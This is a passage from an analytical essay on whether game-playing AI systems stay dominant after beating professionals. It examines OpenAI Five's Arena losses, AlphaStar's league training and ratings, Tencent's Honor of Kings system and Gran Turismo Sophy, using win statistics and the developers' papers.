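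The method avoided coordinated group fights, which OpenAI Five did best, and exploited several of its weaknesses. Berner and colleagues say that early versions put these fights ahead of gathering resources, and fell far behind when opponents avoided them. Later versions learned to gather resources when losing, but still relied heavily on large battles. They had played almost entirely against copies with the same habits, so they probably had little practice against a skilled team that refused to fight.

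Invisible heroes also left the network with incomplete information. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the network kept receiving the hero's last known position and the time since it was last seen. It could learn to treat this position as out of date, but it had to infer where the hero might have gone.

Invisibility alone was not enough to beat the system. WIN.gg reports that OG played Riki, a hero who can become invisible, in the first game of their match and lost. The success of the team that won ten games also weakens an argument made at the time of that match, that the pool of 17 heroes left no good way to split-push. The pool may have lacked the best heroes for split-pushing, but it evidently had some usable ones.

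### Why the streak was not luck

GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. If that is a pooled figure, the 29 teams played about 175 games. Without the ten-game winning streak, they won 32 of about 165, or roughly one in five. Even this rate overstates how well teams did overall, because it excludes those that never won.

If the ten-win team also had a 20 percent chance in each game, the probability of winning ten given games in a row would be

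0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. One might object that the streak attracted attention only because it happened, and that many other teams could have had one. But even if each of the 7,257 games had been a fresh chance to begin such a streak, at 20 percent a game, the probability of seeing one anywhere in the Arena would have been less than one in a thousand.

The team must have been much better than that against this particular opponent. With a uniform prior, its ten wins in ten games give a mean win probability of 0.92 and a 95 percent lower bound of 0.76. The same method earlier gave OpenAI Five a lower bound of 0.79 from its twelve wins over professional teams. The team's figure is somewhat too high because we picked the team for its streak, but anyone who accepts the twelve wins as evidence of superiority should take the ten seriously too.

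OpenAI Five's overall win rate in the Arena corresponds to a lead of almost 900 Elo points over its average opponent, yet it was very likely the underdog against one team.

No comparable method seems to have spread to other teams. The 42 wins were split among 29 teams, so 13 were repeat wins. The ten-win team had nine of those, leaving four among the other 28 teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but that would take six repeat wins, so it cannot be right unless Engadget and OpenAI counted teams differently. New winners also appeared at a fairly steady rate. WIN.gg counts three in the first 1,000 games, which leaves 26 in the remaining 6,257.

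The number of winning teams may not fully show how winning methods spread. Twenty-nine full teams have 145 places, but only 115 players filled them, so some people must have won with more than one team. They may have taken a method with them, or they may just have been very good. Players also shared ideas on Reddit and the chat service Discord, but a method that needs five skilled players acting together is hard to copy in a weekend.

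### What retraining might have fixed

The ten-win team played the same frozen copy of the network in every game, so a team that found a winning pattern could repeat it. In a Reddit Q&A started by OpenAI team member nadipity, the developers said they had exported the copy a few days before. They were still training the network elsewhere but did not expect to replace the copy, because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk.

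Adding the Arena games to the training data would have changed little. The competitive and cooperative games in the Arena totaled 10.7 years of play, about one four-thousandth of the 45,000 years that OpenAI Five had played in training. The developers expected the millions of games between bots to outweigh the human games. In 2017, OpenAI had instead fixed the bot's problem with the magic wand by putting the item into its practice games, so the bot met it repeatedly. To do the same for split-pushing, OpenAI would have needed practice opponents that split-pushed well.

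OpenAI had one tool that might have helped. At an earlier stage, its heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. Berner and colleagues describe how OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes in training and penalising it for leaving them. A later experiment suggested that this had made little difference. The measure could have produced opponents that spread out, though not necessarily ones that knew when to attack a building and when to run. When a participant in nadipity's thread asked how training could adapt if split-pushing proved effective, an OpenAI developer replied that nobody could really measure how far apart two such strategies were for the network, so the change might not be a big leap.

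Training could not fix other weaknesses, because they lay in scripts that the network did not control. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in a tweet quoted by ONE Esports that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training". He considered them only a handicap, and thought the system could still learn many things, including how to handle invisibility. He was probably half right about invisibility. The network could have learned to move more carefully around an unseen enemy, but players reveal invisible heroes with special items, and a script decided what OpenAI Five bought. OpenAI had promising results from letting the network choose its own items, but ran out of time to use that approach.

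Some useful information never reached the network. The developers agreed with a comment in nadipity's thread that OpenAI Five could not see where an enemy had cast Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, and noticed it only after walking in and losing health. It had a similar problem with Fissure, which blocks the way. More games could have taught the system to react faster, but only a programmer could add the missing input. nadipity recalled that the team sometimes took a long time to realise that its own code was stopping the system from doing something.

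A few months of dedicated work would probably have stopped this method from winning ten games in a row. There is much less reason to think longer training alone would have, because even Rerun, the stronger later system, learned by the same kind of self-play.

### Brockman, N0tail and Irpan

GamesBeat quotes Brockman as saying that the Dota community had teamed up during the Arena to catalogue every weakness in OpenAI Five, and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed game bots. This made him more confident that developers can make future AI systems robust.

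The results support Brockman's statement about easy exploits. Thousands of teams tried, fewer than one in a hundred won a game, and nearly all the winners were expert players. This was a great improvement on the 2017 bot, in a much more complicated game. But his claim is about how hard the system was to exploit, and a method that is hard to carry out can still work nearly every time.

OG's captain, Sundstein (N0tail), said that his team would win reliably over 50 games, which was a claim about the effect of practice. Irpan was more interested in people's ability to try new things after seeing only a few examples. The ten-win team is the best evidence that Sundstein was right about the system, although its results don't show what OG would have done. That team's use of invisibility also fits Sundstein's complaint about how the system handled vision.

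Almost nobody played enough to test Sundstein's claim about 50 games. At 20 to 45 minutes a game, 50 games take between 17 and 38 hours. The average player in the Arena spent two and a half hours, and GamesBeat reports that one person spent nearly 30. The average team finished only 1.3 games. The Arena results therefore mostly show how OpenAI Five did against teams with little experience of playing it. Brockman and Sundstein can both be right, because a system that no simple trick can beat could still lose regularly to a strong team with enough practice.

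On 14 April, four days before the Arena opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy. He acknowledged that the system might be too good, as a version of AlphaGo had been when it won 60 out of 60 games against professionals, but noted that far more people would try to beat OpenAI Five. He also expected professional teams to try, since they would get free publicity if they could beat it consistently and could keep quiet if they failed.

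Irpan was proved right on the main point within a week, but he was less right about how it would happen. He wrote that "scale is going to matter more than skill" and joked about a million teams of players rated 3,000, whereas the players who won averaged more than twice that rating. Their winning method, split-pushing, is a standard answer to a team that attacks in a group, so it was not much of a gimmick, though the ten-win team adapted it to OpenAI Five's habits. After the OG match, gwern had proposed a stricter test. If the whole Dota 2 community, working together, could neither drag OpenAI Five into long games nor find a trick against it, one could safely conclude that it was very good. OpenAI Five failed that test against a single team, though most people would still call it very good.

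### A weekend and a season

The Arena was open for only four days, so it may not have revealed methods that take weeks to prepare, including ones that work better than the ten-win team's. A professional team preparing for a rival watches recordings, forms a plan, practises it together and revises it after each defeat. Few teams in the Arena had time for this, and there was no prize to justify the effort.

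A season would also have given OpenAI time to respond. It had needed only two days to deal with the magic wand in 2017, and it could have learned from losses to well-prepared teams what training lacked. Dominance would have depended on whether opponents found new methods faster than OpenAI could fix the system. The Arena results can't settle this, because OpenAI did not update the system during the event.

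Valve would also have kept changing the game. One of OpenAI Five's developers wrote in nadipity's thread that the system's understanding would fall a little further behind with every update. A frozen system would have become weaker against people who kept up with the new rules, even if nobody had studied it. OpenAI would have had to keep paying for training just to stay level, and the developers had decided against that before the weekend was over. One of them wrote that after the win over OG there was "not as much to be gained" from further competition.

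## AlphaStar: ten wins over professionals, then a year without dominance

While OpenAI Five was in training, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was building AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. In this video game, usually played one against one, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units, and professionals specialise in one race. As in Dota 2, players see only the parts of the map near their own units. But a StarCraft player may command hundreds of units instead of one hero, so fast, accurate control matters a great deal.

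AlphaStar helps test whether beating top professionals leads to dominance under two conditions that OpenAI Five left untested. DeepMind trained it against opponents whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses, and eventually had it play the full game.

### Ten games, ten agents

Korzekwa, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, gives a timeline of AlphaStar's development in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). When someone asked Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, on 3 November 2018 whether people could play it that day, he said it was still a bit early. On 12 December, AlphaStar beat the professional player Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0. A week later, it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a stronger professional, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019.

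The wins over TLO are weaker evidence than the wins over MaNa, because all the games were Protoss against Protoss, on a single map, and TLO is a Zerg player. He had prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss, and Synced (2019) quotes him as rating his Protoss play "not pro level", though still among the best in the world. According to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), MaNa specialises in Protoss and seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship circuit. With the uniform prior used for OpenAI Five, five straight wins over MaNa give AlphaStar a mean win probability of 0.86, with a 95 percent lower bound of 0.61.

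Even so, Korzekwa warns that the result does not show AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. One reason for caution is that MaNa never met the same opponent twice. According to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), training produced a large pool of agents with different styles. For each game, DeepMind drew a new agent from the pool's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that the rest of the pool could exploit least. A player who spotted a bad habit in one game therefore could not be sure that the next agent shared it. OpenAI Five's opponents in the Arena, by contrast, faced the same frozen network every time.

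Unfamiliar tactics may also have helped AlphaStar. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, AI researcher Vanessa Volz said some of its strategies, such as building far more of certain units than people do, were new to the professionals. In those cases its advantage may have been surprise rather than better reasoning, and surprise wears off as people study the recordings.

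### MaNa's live win

A human player sees the map through a camera that shows a small part at a time. The ten agents that won in December instead received a list of every visible unit on the map. They could not see hidden enemies, but never had to choose where to look. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa played it live on the day of the announcement.

MaNa won by harassing AlphaStar's base. He repeatedly flew in a few units by transport, lifted them out when AlphaStar's army turned back to deal with them, and returned when it set off again. Meanwhile he built a force of Immortals, heavy units effective against the Stalkers that made up most of AlphaStar's army. A forum report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), credits his win to careful scouting and these Immortals.

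One defeat is weak evidence about strength, since a system that wins 86 percent of its games still loses one in seven. The way AlphaStar lost is more informative, because it kept making the same mistake. As Korzekwa points out, the best humans do not win tournament matches by getting each other to repeat an obvious error.

He considers three explanations: the agent could not handle the camera, it had trained too little, or all the agents had flaws like this and MaNa had finally found one. He favours the first two. This agent rarely split its forces, which fits with it having trouble watching two places at once. It had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO. Those agents had lost 94 percent of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa. A columnist at The Escapist doubted that the camera was to blame.

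The December games don't rule out the third explanation, because MaNa had only one game to find each agent's flaws. Even if the camera caused the mistake, the defeat is still evidence against the claim that AlphaStar could beat professionals under their own conditions, because the version that lost was the one that played under conditions closer to theirs.

### Speed and precision

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won by making better decisions. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind later added that TLO's figure was high because of how he used his keyboard, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

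Average action rates don't show what the actions are for. Korzekwa found that MaNa had a higher five-second peak than AlphaStar in their second game, at 615 actions a minute against 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it moved units individually, targeted the most vulnerable enemies and timed special abilities exactly.

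Korzekwa then compared peak rates in 15 recorded games between human professionals. They often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, but usually peaked between 200 and 350 in combat. Once he set aside repeated clicks and orders to buildings, he could not confidently identify anyone above 400 to 450 in combat. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst of nearly 500 or more. It exceeded 500 in combat six times, with no wasted or misplaced clicks. One human professional won a game without exceeding 215 in combat.

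He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to establish than many critics thought. He judged for himself which moments counted as combat, and he is not an expert player. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* objected that people can click fast enough to control units one by one, but cannot work out quickly enough where each should go. On this view, AlphaStar's fast control came from fast thinking, which is a real advantage.

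Both sides may be right about the cause, but the objection does not make the inference valid. If AlphaStar won mainly by controlling units in battle, the wins are weaker evidence of its judgement in the rest of the game, where MaNa beat it in January.

DeepMind tightened the limits for the next version. An agent could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera counted as an action. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report that, in smaller training runs, halving this limit lowered the agent's rating by only 4 Elo points, while removing it lowered the rating by almost 150. They suggest that agents free to act faster spent their training on battlefield control and learned fewer strategies. Speed was evidently not essential to training a strong agent, but these tests measured play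 against other agents, so they don't show how much speed helped against MaNa.

### League training

In StarCraft II, as in rock-paper-scissors, each type of army beats some types and loses to others. An agent trained by plain self-play may therefore keep switching armies without improving, going from A to B, which beats A, then to C, which beats B, and then back to A, which beats C.

One remedy is to train against all earlier versions equally, but this wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats. It also gives little weight to a rare strategy that beats the agent every time. DeepMind instead used a league in which agents with different goals train against each other.

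1. Every agent starts by imitating people. DeepMind trained networks to predict the players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. An agent that started from random play would have almost no chance of discovering, for example, how to build and use air units, because using them badly is worse than not building them.

2. *Main agents*, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They play 35 percent of their games against current main agents and 50 percent against past members of the league. The rest go mainly to old opponents that they can no longer beat, and to past exploiters.

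3. *Main exploiters* play only against the main agents, and their task is to find weaknesses. Once an exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the league. The exploiter then goes back to imitating humans and starts looking for another weakness.

4. *League exploiters* look for strategies that nobody in the league can handle. Frozen copies of them also join the league, and they sometimes start again from human imitation.

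The main agents meet difficult opponents more often. If x is an agent's chance of beating a past opponent, it plays that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where p controls how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up five times as often as one that it beats 90 percent of the time. An opponent that it always beats never comes up. The aim is to leave no opponent unbeaten, rather than to raise the average win rate.

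A comparison of training methods by Vinyals and colleagues shows why the average can mislead. Plain self-play produced an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against difficult past opponents. But the self-play agent's win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the agent trained on the mix. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

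League training supplies the kind of practice opponents that OpenAI Five lacked against split-pushing, but an exploiter can find only the weaknesses that a learning program can discover in the time available, starting from ordinary human play. People can still use any strategy it misses, a problem researchers later ran into when they used similar training to repair Go programs.

The final league had 12 agents in training: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Over 44 days it accumulated nearly 900 frozen players.

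### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the best theoretical explanation of why more training might produce dominance even though cycles can trap a learning system. Czarnecki had also worked on AlphaStar. As the opening section described, the paper proposes that games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of cycles as the width.

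"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that strategies of middling skill can form extremely long cycles, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can pass n bits of information to the other through its moves while both can still win or lose. One can then design 2ⁿ strategies that each start by encoding an identity number in their moves. Each strategy decodes its opponent's number, looks up in a table which of the two should win, and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle of all 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, n is at least 1,000. These strategies are weak, and nobody would play them in earnest, so the proof doesn't show how much cycling remains among the strongest strategies.

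The evidence for a narrow top comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of several small games, including noughts and crosses and Go on a three-by-three board. When they sorted the programs into groups by strength, the largest groups were in the middle. Their StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's league, whose players had been trained and so may not be a fair sample of possible strategies.

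Extrapolating from a win to later dominance is easiest to justify in a simplified model where a game's strategies form layers, and every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below. The highest layers contain few strategies, so a system there needs only a few training opponents to cover all the styles at its level. Any strategy that beats all of those opponents must belong to a higher layer. If a win over a leading professional shows that a system has reached these small layers, more training should raise it above the layer of the best humans, where it would beat every human.

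AlphaStar's league offers some support. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among its Protoss players and found about three million that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. So the main agents, which were the strong all-round players, had a fairly clear order of strength.

But Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games do not divide into such neat layers. Their method for sorting the programs finds the mixture of strategies that is hardest to exploit, puts those strategies in the top group, removes them and repeats. It guarantees only that a higher group as a whole does at least as well as a lower one. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw that beat paper but lost to rock and scissors, the original three would form the top group. The fourth would fall into a lower group because it loses on average to an even mixture of the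 three. Yet it would beat paper every time, so a system that always plays paper can belong to the top group and still lose reliably to one in a lower group.

### Grandmaster

The new version began playing on Battle.net, the game's official online service, in July 2019. It played all three races, on four maps, with the camera and the tighter speed limits. Opponents had agreed to take part but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues report that the final agents placed above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Each reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

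Battle.net's rating system works much like Elo. A player rated d points above an opponent has about a Φ(d / 568) chance of winning, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. TLO had a rating of 6,336 with his usual race, so we can estimate how the final agents would have done against him.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Ranked European players above it | Estimated chance of beating TLO |
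|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | about 63 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | about 126 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | about 216 | 19% |

A rating based on thirty games is rough, and the Protoss agent could easily have been TLO's equal or better. Still, ten months after AlphaStar beat TLO five times in a row, he would have been a slight favourite against its best agent, based on these ratings. AlphaStar was now playing a harder version of the game, and TLO would have been playing his own race, so it had not simply become weaker. In January, DeepMind had estimated the camera agent's rating at over 7,000 from games within the league. That estimate covered only one map and one pairing of races, but the gap between it and the later rating is a reason not to treat such internal ratings as forecasts of results against people.

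Vinyals told reporters that 50 to 100 players in the world could probably still beat AlphaStar, according to Fortune. In a statement for *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 announcement of the new results, MaNa praised the new limits but said, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

AlphaStar's rating was still rising. The agents DeepMind tested after 27 days of league training were at about the 99.5th percentile, which corresponds to a rating near 5,530. After 44 days the average rating was about 6,050, some 520 points higher. The Protoss agent would have needed about 1,380 more points to have a 99 percent chance of beating a player with TLO's rating. That would have taken about four more months if each doubling of training time kept adding the same number of points, and less if the daily gain had held steady.

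This extrapolation improves on the one for OpenAI Five in that its ratings come from games against people, but it is probably still too optimistic. DeepMind stopped the 27-day test while the agents' ratings were climbing, so the later gain may be smaller than it looks, and TLO was not the best player in the world.

The extrapolation also assumes that opponents meet AlphaStar without preparation. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. AlphaStar played anonymously, which made the rating fair but also kept most players from practising against it.

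### Players who recognised it, and Serral

Some players worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar, partly because it never used control groups, the shortcut keys people use to select sets of units. Korzekwa looked at recordings they shared, in which the suspected agents sometimes trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck, or persisted with a failing plan. Lowko, a Dutch player in the top 2 percent, beat one of them and noticed its odd behaviour only near the end. These flaws resemble the one that MaNa used in January, which makes it less likely that a week's training fully explains his win.

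AlphaStar also lost one game to an unusual army of only air units. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) wrote that players who knew what they were facing could exploit several weaknesses, including air armies, blocking entrances and the move into the late game. Nobody kept a tally of such wins like the one from OpenAI's Arena, so it is unclear how reliable these methods were.

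The obvious test was a match against Joona Sotala (Serral), the Finnish Zerg player who won the 2018 world championship. The only accounts of such games are unofficial, and they report different results. Another poster in the same thread wrote, before November 2019, that Serral had beaten AlphaStar's Terran agent. The LessWrong post *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* states that the version shown at BlizzCon, the publisher's convention, beat him in a best-of-five match. Digital Trends reported in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* that visitors could play AlphaStar there on 1 and 2 November. DeepMind had published its paper two days earlier, so the paper does not cover those games.

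Both accounts could be true, since they concern different games. If AlphaStar did win the match, that would be impressive, but a player with a 40 percent chance of winning each game wins a best of five nearly a third of the time. The same LessWrong post reports that people could reliably beat the BlizzCon version with tactics designed for use against AI. If so, AlphaStar could beat the champion in ordinary play without being dominant.

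### After October 2019

DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete. David Silver, another of AlphaStar's developers, said that the laboratory "may rest at this point" rather than try to make the system much stronger. Like OpenAI, DeepMind stopped while its system's ratings were still rising. More months of training might have taken AlphaStar past the 50 to 100 players still ahead of it.

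In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues when someone would publicly show a StarCraft agent that was clearly better than the best humans while playing from the screen image at human speed. The median answer from 20 people was two years. Researchers have kept using the game, but as of December 2026 no system is known to have met that standard, or to have consistently beaten the best players under AlphaStar's easier conditions.

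## Honor of Kings and Gran Turismo: developers who kept going

OpenAI and DeepMind stopped while their systems were still improving, so nobody knows how much better those systems would have become with another year of work. Tencent and Sony kept developing theirs for longer. Tencent publishes Honor of Kings, a five-on-five mobile game much like Dota 2, and Sony makes the console that runs the racing game Gran Turismo.

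Both companies could use a strong artificial player in their own products. According to Tencent's main paper on its system, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the company added weaker versions as opponents in Honor of Kings, a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game, and used similar methods to test whether changes to a hero would unbalance the game. Tencent therefore still had a reason to pay for training after its first win over professionals.

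### The jungle invasion of November 2018

Tencent's first complete system learned by imitation. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Tencent trained a separate network for each hero on recorded games by the top 1 percent of players. Training each network took about 36 hours on 16 graphics processors (GPUs).

In November 2018 the developers invited some of the top-ranked players in Sichuan province, who often played as a team, and encouraged them to vary their strategy. The system won the first four games. On 9 November it lost two in a row to the same opening. The players invaded the system's jungle, the area between the lanes where heroes kill monsters for gold and experience, and then pushed down the middle. Once ahead, they stayed close together to protect one another. Their leads in kills were narrow, at 23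 to 22 and 37 to 32.

Tencent searched its recordings for team fights in a team's own jungle and trained the networks further on those. Six days later the system won two games against the human team, and two more the next day. Ye and colleagues report that it had learned to handle the invasion. The four wins alone are weak evidence of this, because a system that wins two games in three, its rate until then, would win four in a row about 20 percent of the time.

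Tencent fixed the weakness quickly because people already used the tactic against each other, which gave it recordings of how good players respond. OpenAI trained its system without human games, so it had no such examples for split-pushing. Recordings of human games would not have helped Tencent against a tactic that works only on machines.

That December the system beat a semi-professional team of two former professionals and three well-known players in 13 minutes, with 12 kills on each side.

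### From ten heroes to forty

Tencent then turned to self-play, starting with a one-against-one version that reached professional level after about 70 hours of training, according to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). This version beat five professionals in best-of-five matches, losing only one game.

Tencent's AI first beat a team of five active professionals on 2 August 2019, at a tournament in Kuala Lumpur. The Star's *Tencent's AI beats human players to win Honour Of Kings mobile game* (2019) reports that the game took 30 minutes. The win is less impressive because the five players came from five different clubs, according to Synced (2019). The ten heroes that Synced lists for the game also exactly match one of the fixed groups that Tencent later used in training, so the winning system may have been able to play only those ten.

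Forty heroes can form about 214 billion pairs of opposing teams, some 44,000 times as many as the 17 heroes of OpenAI Five. When Tencent trained a network on random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI had, it improved very slowly. After 480 hours it was still 400 Elo points below the target, the rating of a system trained on only ten heroes. Tencent solved this by changing the order in which the network learned.

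1. It divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two evenly matched teams, using win rates from human games. A small "teacher" network learned each match-up by self-play.

2. It combined the four teachers into one larger "student" network, a step called distillation. The student played the teachers' match-ups, and at each moment Tencent compared its output with the teacher's. Training reduced the total

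   L = Σᵢ E[ H(πᵢ, π) + Σₖ (Vᵢᵏ − Vᵏ)² ],

   where πᵢ is teacher i's policy and π the student's. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives a low probability to actions that the teacher favours. Vᵢᵏ and Vᵏ are their forecasts of future reward of type k, such as gold or kills. Because the student chose the moves, it received corrections in the situations that its own play led to.

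3. The student then continued with self-play on random line-ups from all 40 heroes.

The three stages took 144, 48 and 144 hours, or two weeks in all, on 320 GPUs and 35,000 ordinary processors. That is about 108,000 GPU-hours, not counting failed experiments. Tencent's cluster could run six or seven experiments of this size at once.

OpenAI may have failed to get past 17 heroes because of its method rather than a lack of computing power, although what worked in Honor of Kings might not have worked in Dota 2. A forecast based on Tencent's original training curve would have been badly wrong about the 40-hero game, because it could not have accounted for the new method.

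Tencent also needed a new way to draft. It generated 30 million games through self-play and trained a small network on them to predict the winner from the ten heroes alone. During a draft, the system looks ahead through possible picks and replies, concentrating on the promising ones. A second network estimates how good each unfinished draft is, so the search doesn't have to continue to the last pick. In test games, this method won 68 percent of the time against picking the heroes with the highest win rates, and 86 percent against random picks.

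### Forty wins in 42 matches

A version with 20 heroes won all 30 of its matches against professional teams. The 40-hero version then played current professional teams every week from 13 February to 30 April 2020 and won 40 of 42 matches. Tencent encouraged the teams to use their best heroes and try different strategies.

The following table applies the uniform prior of the earlier sections to these records, with OpenAI Five's for comparison.

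| System | Record against professionals | Mean chance of winning | 95% lower bound | Chance that it wins over 95% of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five after August 2018, 17 heroes | 12–0 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Tencent, 20 heroes | 30–0 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 80% |
| Tencent, 40 heroes | 40–2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 36% |

The two defeats don't show that the extra heroes weakened the system. If both versions had been equally strong, both defeats would still have fallen among the later 42 matches about a third of the time. But given the two defeats, the chance that the 40-hero version would win more than 99 percent of such matches is, on this calculation, under 1 percent.

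Nine months after the game in Kuala Lumpur, Tencent's system was a heavy favourite against professional teams, with a hero pool at least twice the size of OpenAI Five's. No other team game so far supports the one-year forecast as well. The weekly schedule also gave the professionals more time to prepare than OG had, though Tencent does not report how often each team returned or whether it updated the network between matches.

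Fast reactions may have contributed. The system responded in 193 milliseconds on average and read thousands of values directly from the game. It took about 80 actions a minute, matching the rate of top players.

Tencent also ran a public test of the system from 1 to 5 May 2020. According to Tencent's paper, the test admitted only players at about the highest rank, although the South China Morning Post described the company's public trial that year as open to anyone. Participants could play as often as they liked, and anyone who won received an honorary title and rewards in the game. The system won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7 percent.

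This is a far larger sample than the 7,257 games in OpenAI's Arena, and against a stronger field. But the system also lost 14,767 games, and Tencent published neither a breakdown by team nor an account of how people won. The defeats could have come from 150 teams that each found a method that won about 100 games, or from thousands of teams that each got lucky once or twice. Only the first case would mean that the system had a serious weakness. The jungle invasion of 2018 is the only winning tactic that Tencent has described in its papers, and it worked against the older, imitation-trained system.

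People also learned from the system, which seldom used the standard human opening of sending heroes to all three lanes. A professional coach told Tencent that his players had copied some of its ways of sharing resources and gained slightly more gold and experience in parts of the game. So if a developer stops training its system, the system's opponents can keep improving, partly by imitating it.

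In October 2020, Tencent's system could play 40 of the 101 heroes in Honor of Kings, and Tencent was training a version to play all of them. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives the total as 113 heroes and still lists the system as playing 40.

### Gran Turismo Sophy loses, then wins

Sony AI's racing system, Gran Turismo Sophy, lost its first contest with a top human team. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, report two events, on 2 July and 21 October 2021, in which four copies of Sophy raced against four of the world's best drivers on the same three tracks. First place earned ten points and last place one, with double points on the final track, Sarthe. The human team won in July by 86 points to 70, and Sophy won in October by 104 to 52.

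Sophy was already fast enough in July. On the same day, three other champions tried to beat its lap times on an empty track, and all three failed. But driving alone and driving in traffic require different skills, and Sony AI had trained a separate policy for each.

In the article's *Peer Review File*, the developers tell referees what went wrong. Sophy was timid near other cars, and at one point slowed down and moved aside to let a human driver pass. It also started races badly and failed to use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead.

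The Gran Turismo developers responded by adding practice for these situations, enlarging the network, adjusting its inputs and rewards, and giving it better opponents. The new policy could race both in traffic and on an empty track, although on Sarthe they used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. In tests, the October versions consistently beat the July ones.

Training the old system for longer would probably not have achieved this. Sophy's lap times on an empty track stopped improving after about ten days. After that, its skill at particular manoeuvres rose and fell as training continued, so the team saved thousands of versions and chose among them using races, tests and human judgement. Training the final policies took 12 days on 20 PlayStations, which was little computation compared with what the other systems used. The team spent most of the four months between the events finding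 out what practice Sophy lacked.

Plain self-play was inadequate for a related reason. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier into a corner than Sophy would. If Sophy has raced only against copies of itself, it hits the car in front, and the race judges can penalise it. Learning some skills also depends on what opponents do. If they always drive on the right of a straight, Sophy learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem. With advice from a retired competitive driver, they set up important situations on each track and used simple controllers to make opponents follow lines that Sophy would otherwise rarely meet.

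This kind of practice depends on someone knowing which situations matter, which is easier when the whole race is on a known track. According to Scientific American, each version of Sophy specialised in one type of car on one track.

The rematch had only three races, but Sophy took first and second place in all of them. If every finishing order of the eight cars were equally likely, that would happen about 1 percent of the time. On Sarthe, one copy of Sophy collided with a human driver in the first series of bends, fell to last place and still won.

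### How much room a race leaves for exploits

In a time trial, opponents cannot interfere with each other, so neither can exploit the other's weaknesses. Drivers also cannot form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because a lower time always beats a higher one. People can still catch up by copying the AI. After seeing Sophy's line on the Maggiore track, Valerio Gallo improved his best lap from 114.466 seconds to 114.181, which was faster than the 114.249 with which Sophy had beaten him in July.

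The developers acknowledge, however, that in head-to-head races Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even if the other driver has room to use the reduced air resistance behind it and pass back. It also fights to overtake a driver who is about to serve a penalty, when it could wait for that driver to slow down. It does not keep track of individual opponents' weaknesses. In the July race, Takuma Miyazono's teammate Tomoaki Yamanaka defended against a badly timed attempt by Sophy to pass by braking early and holding the inside of the corner.

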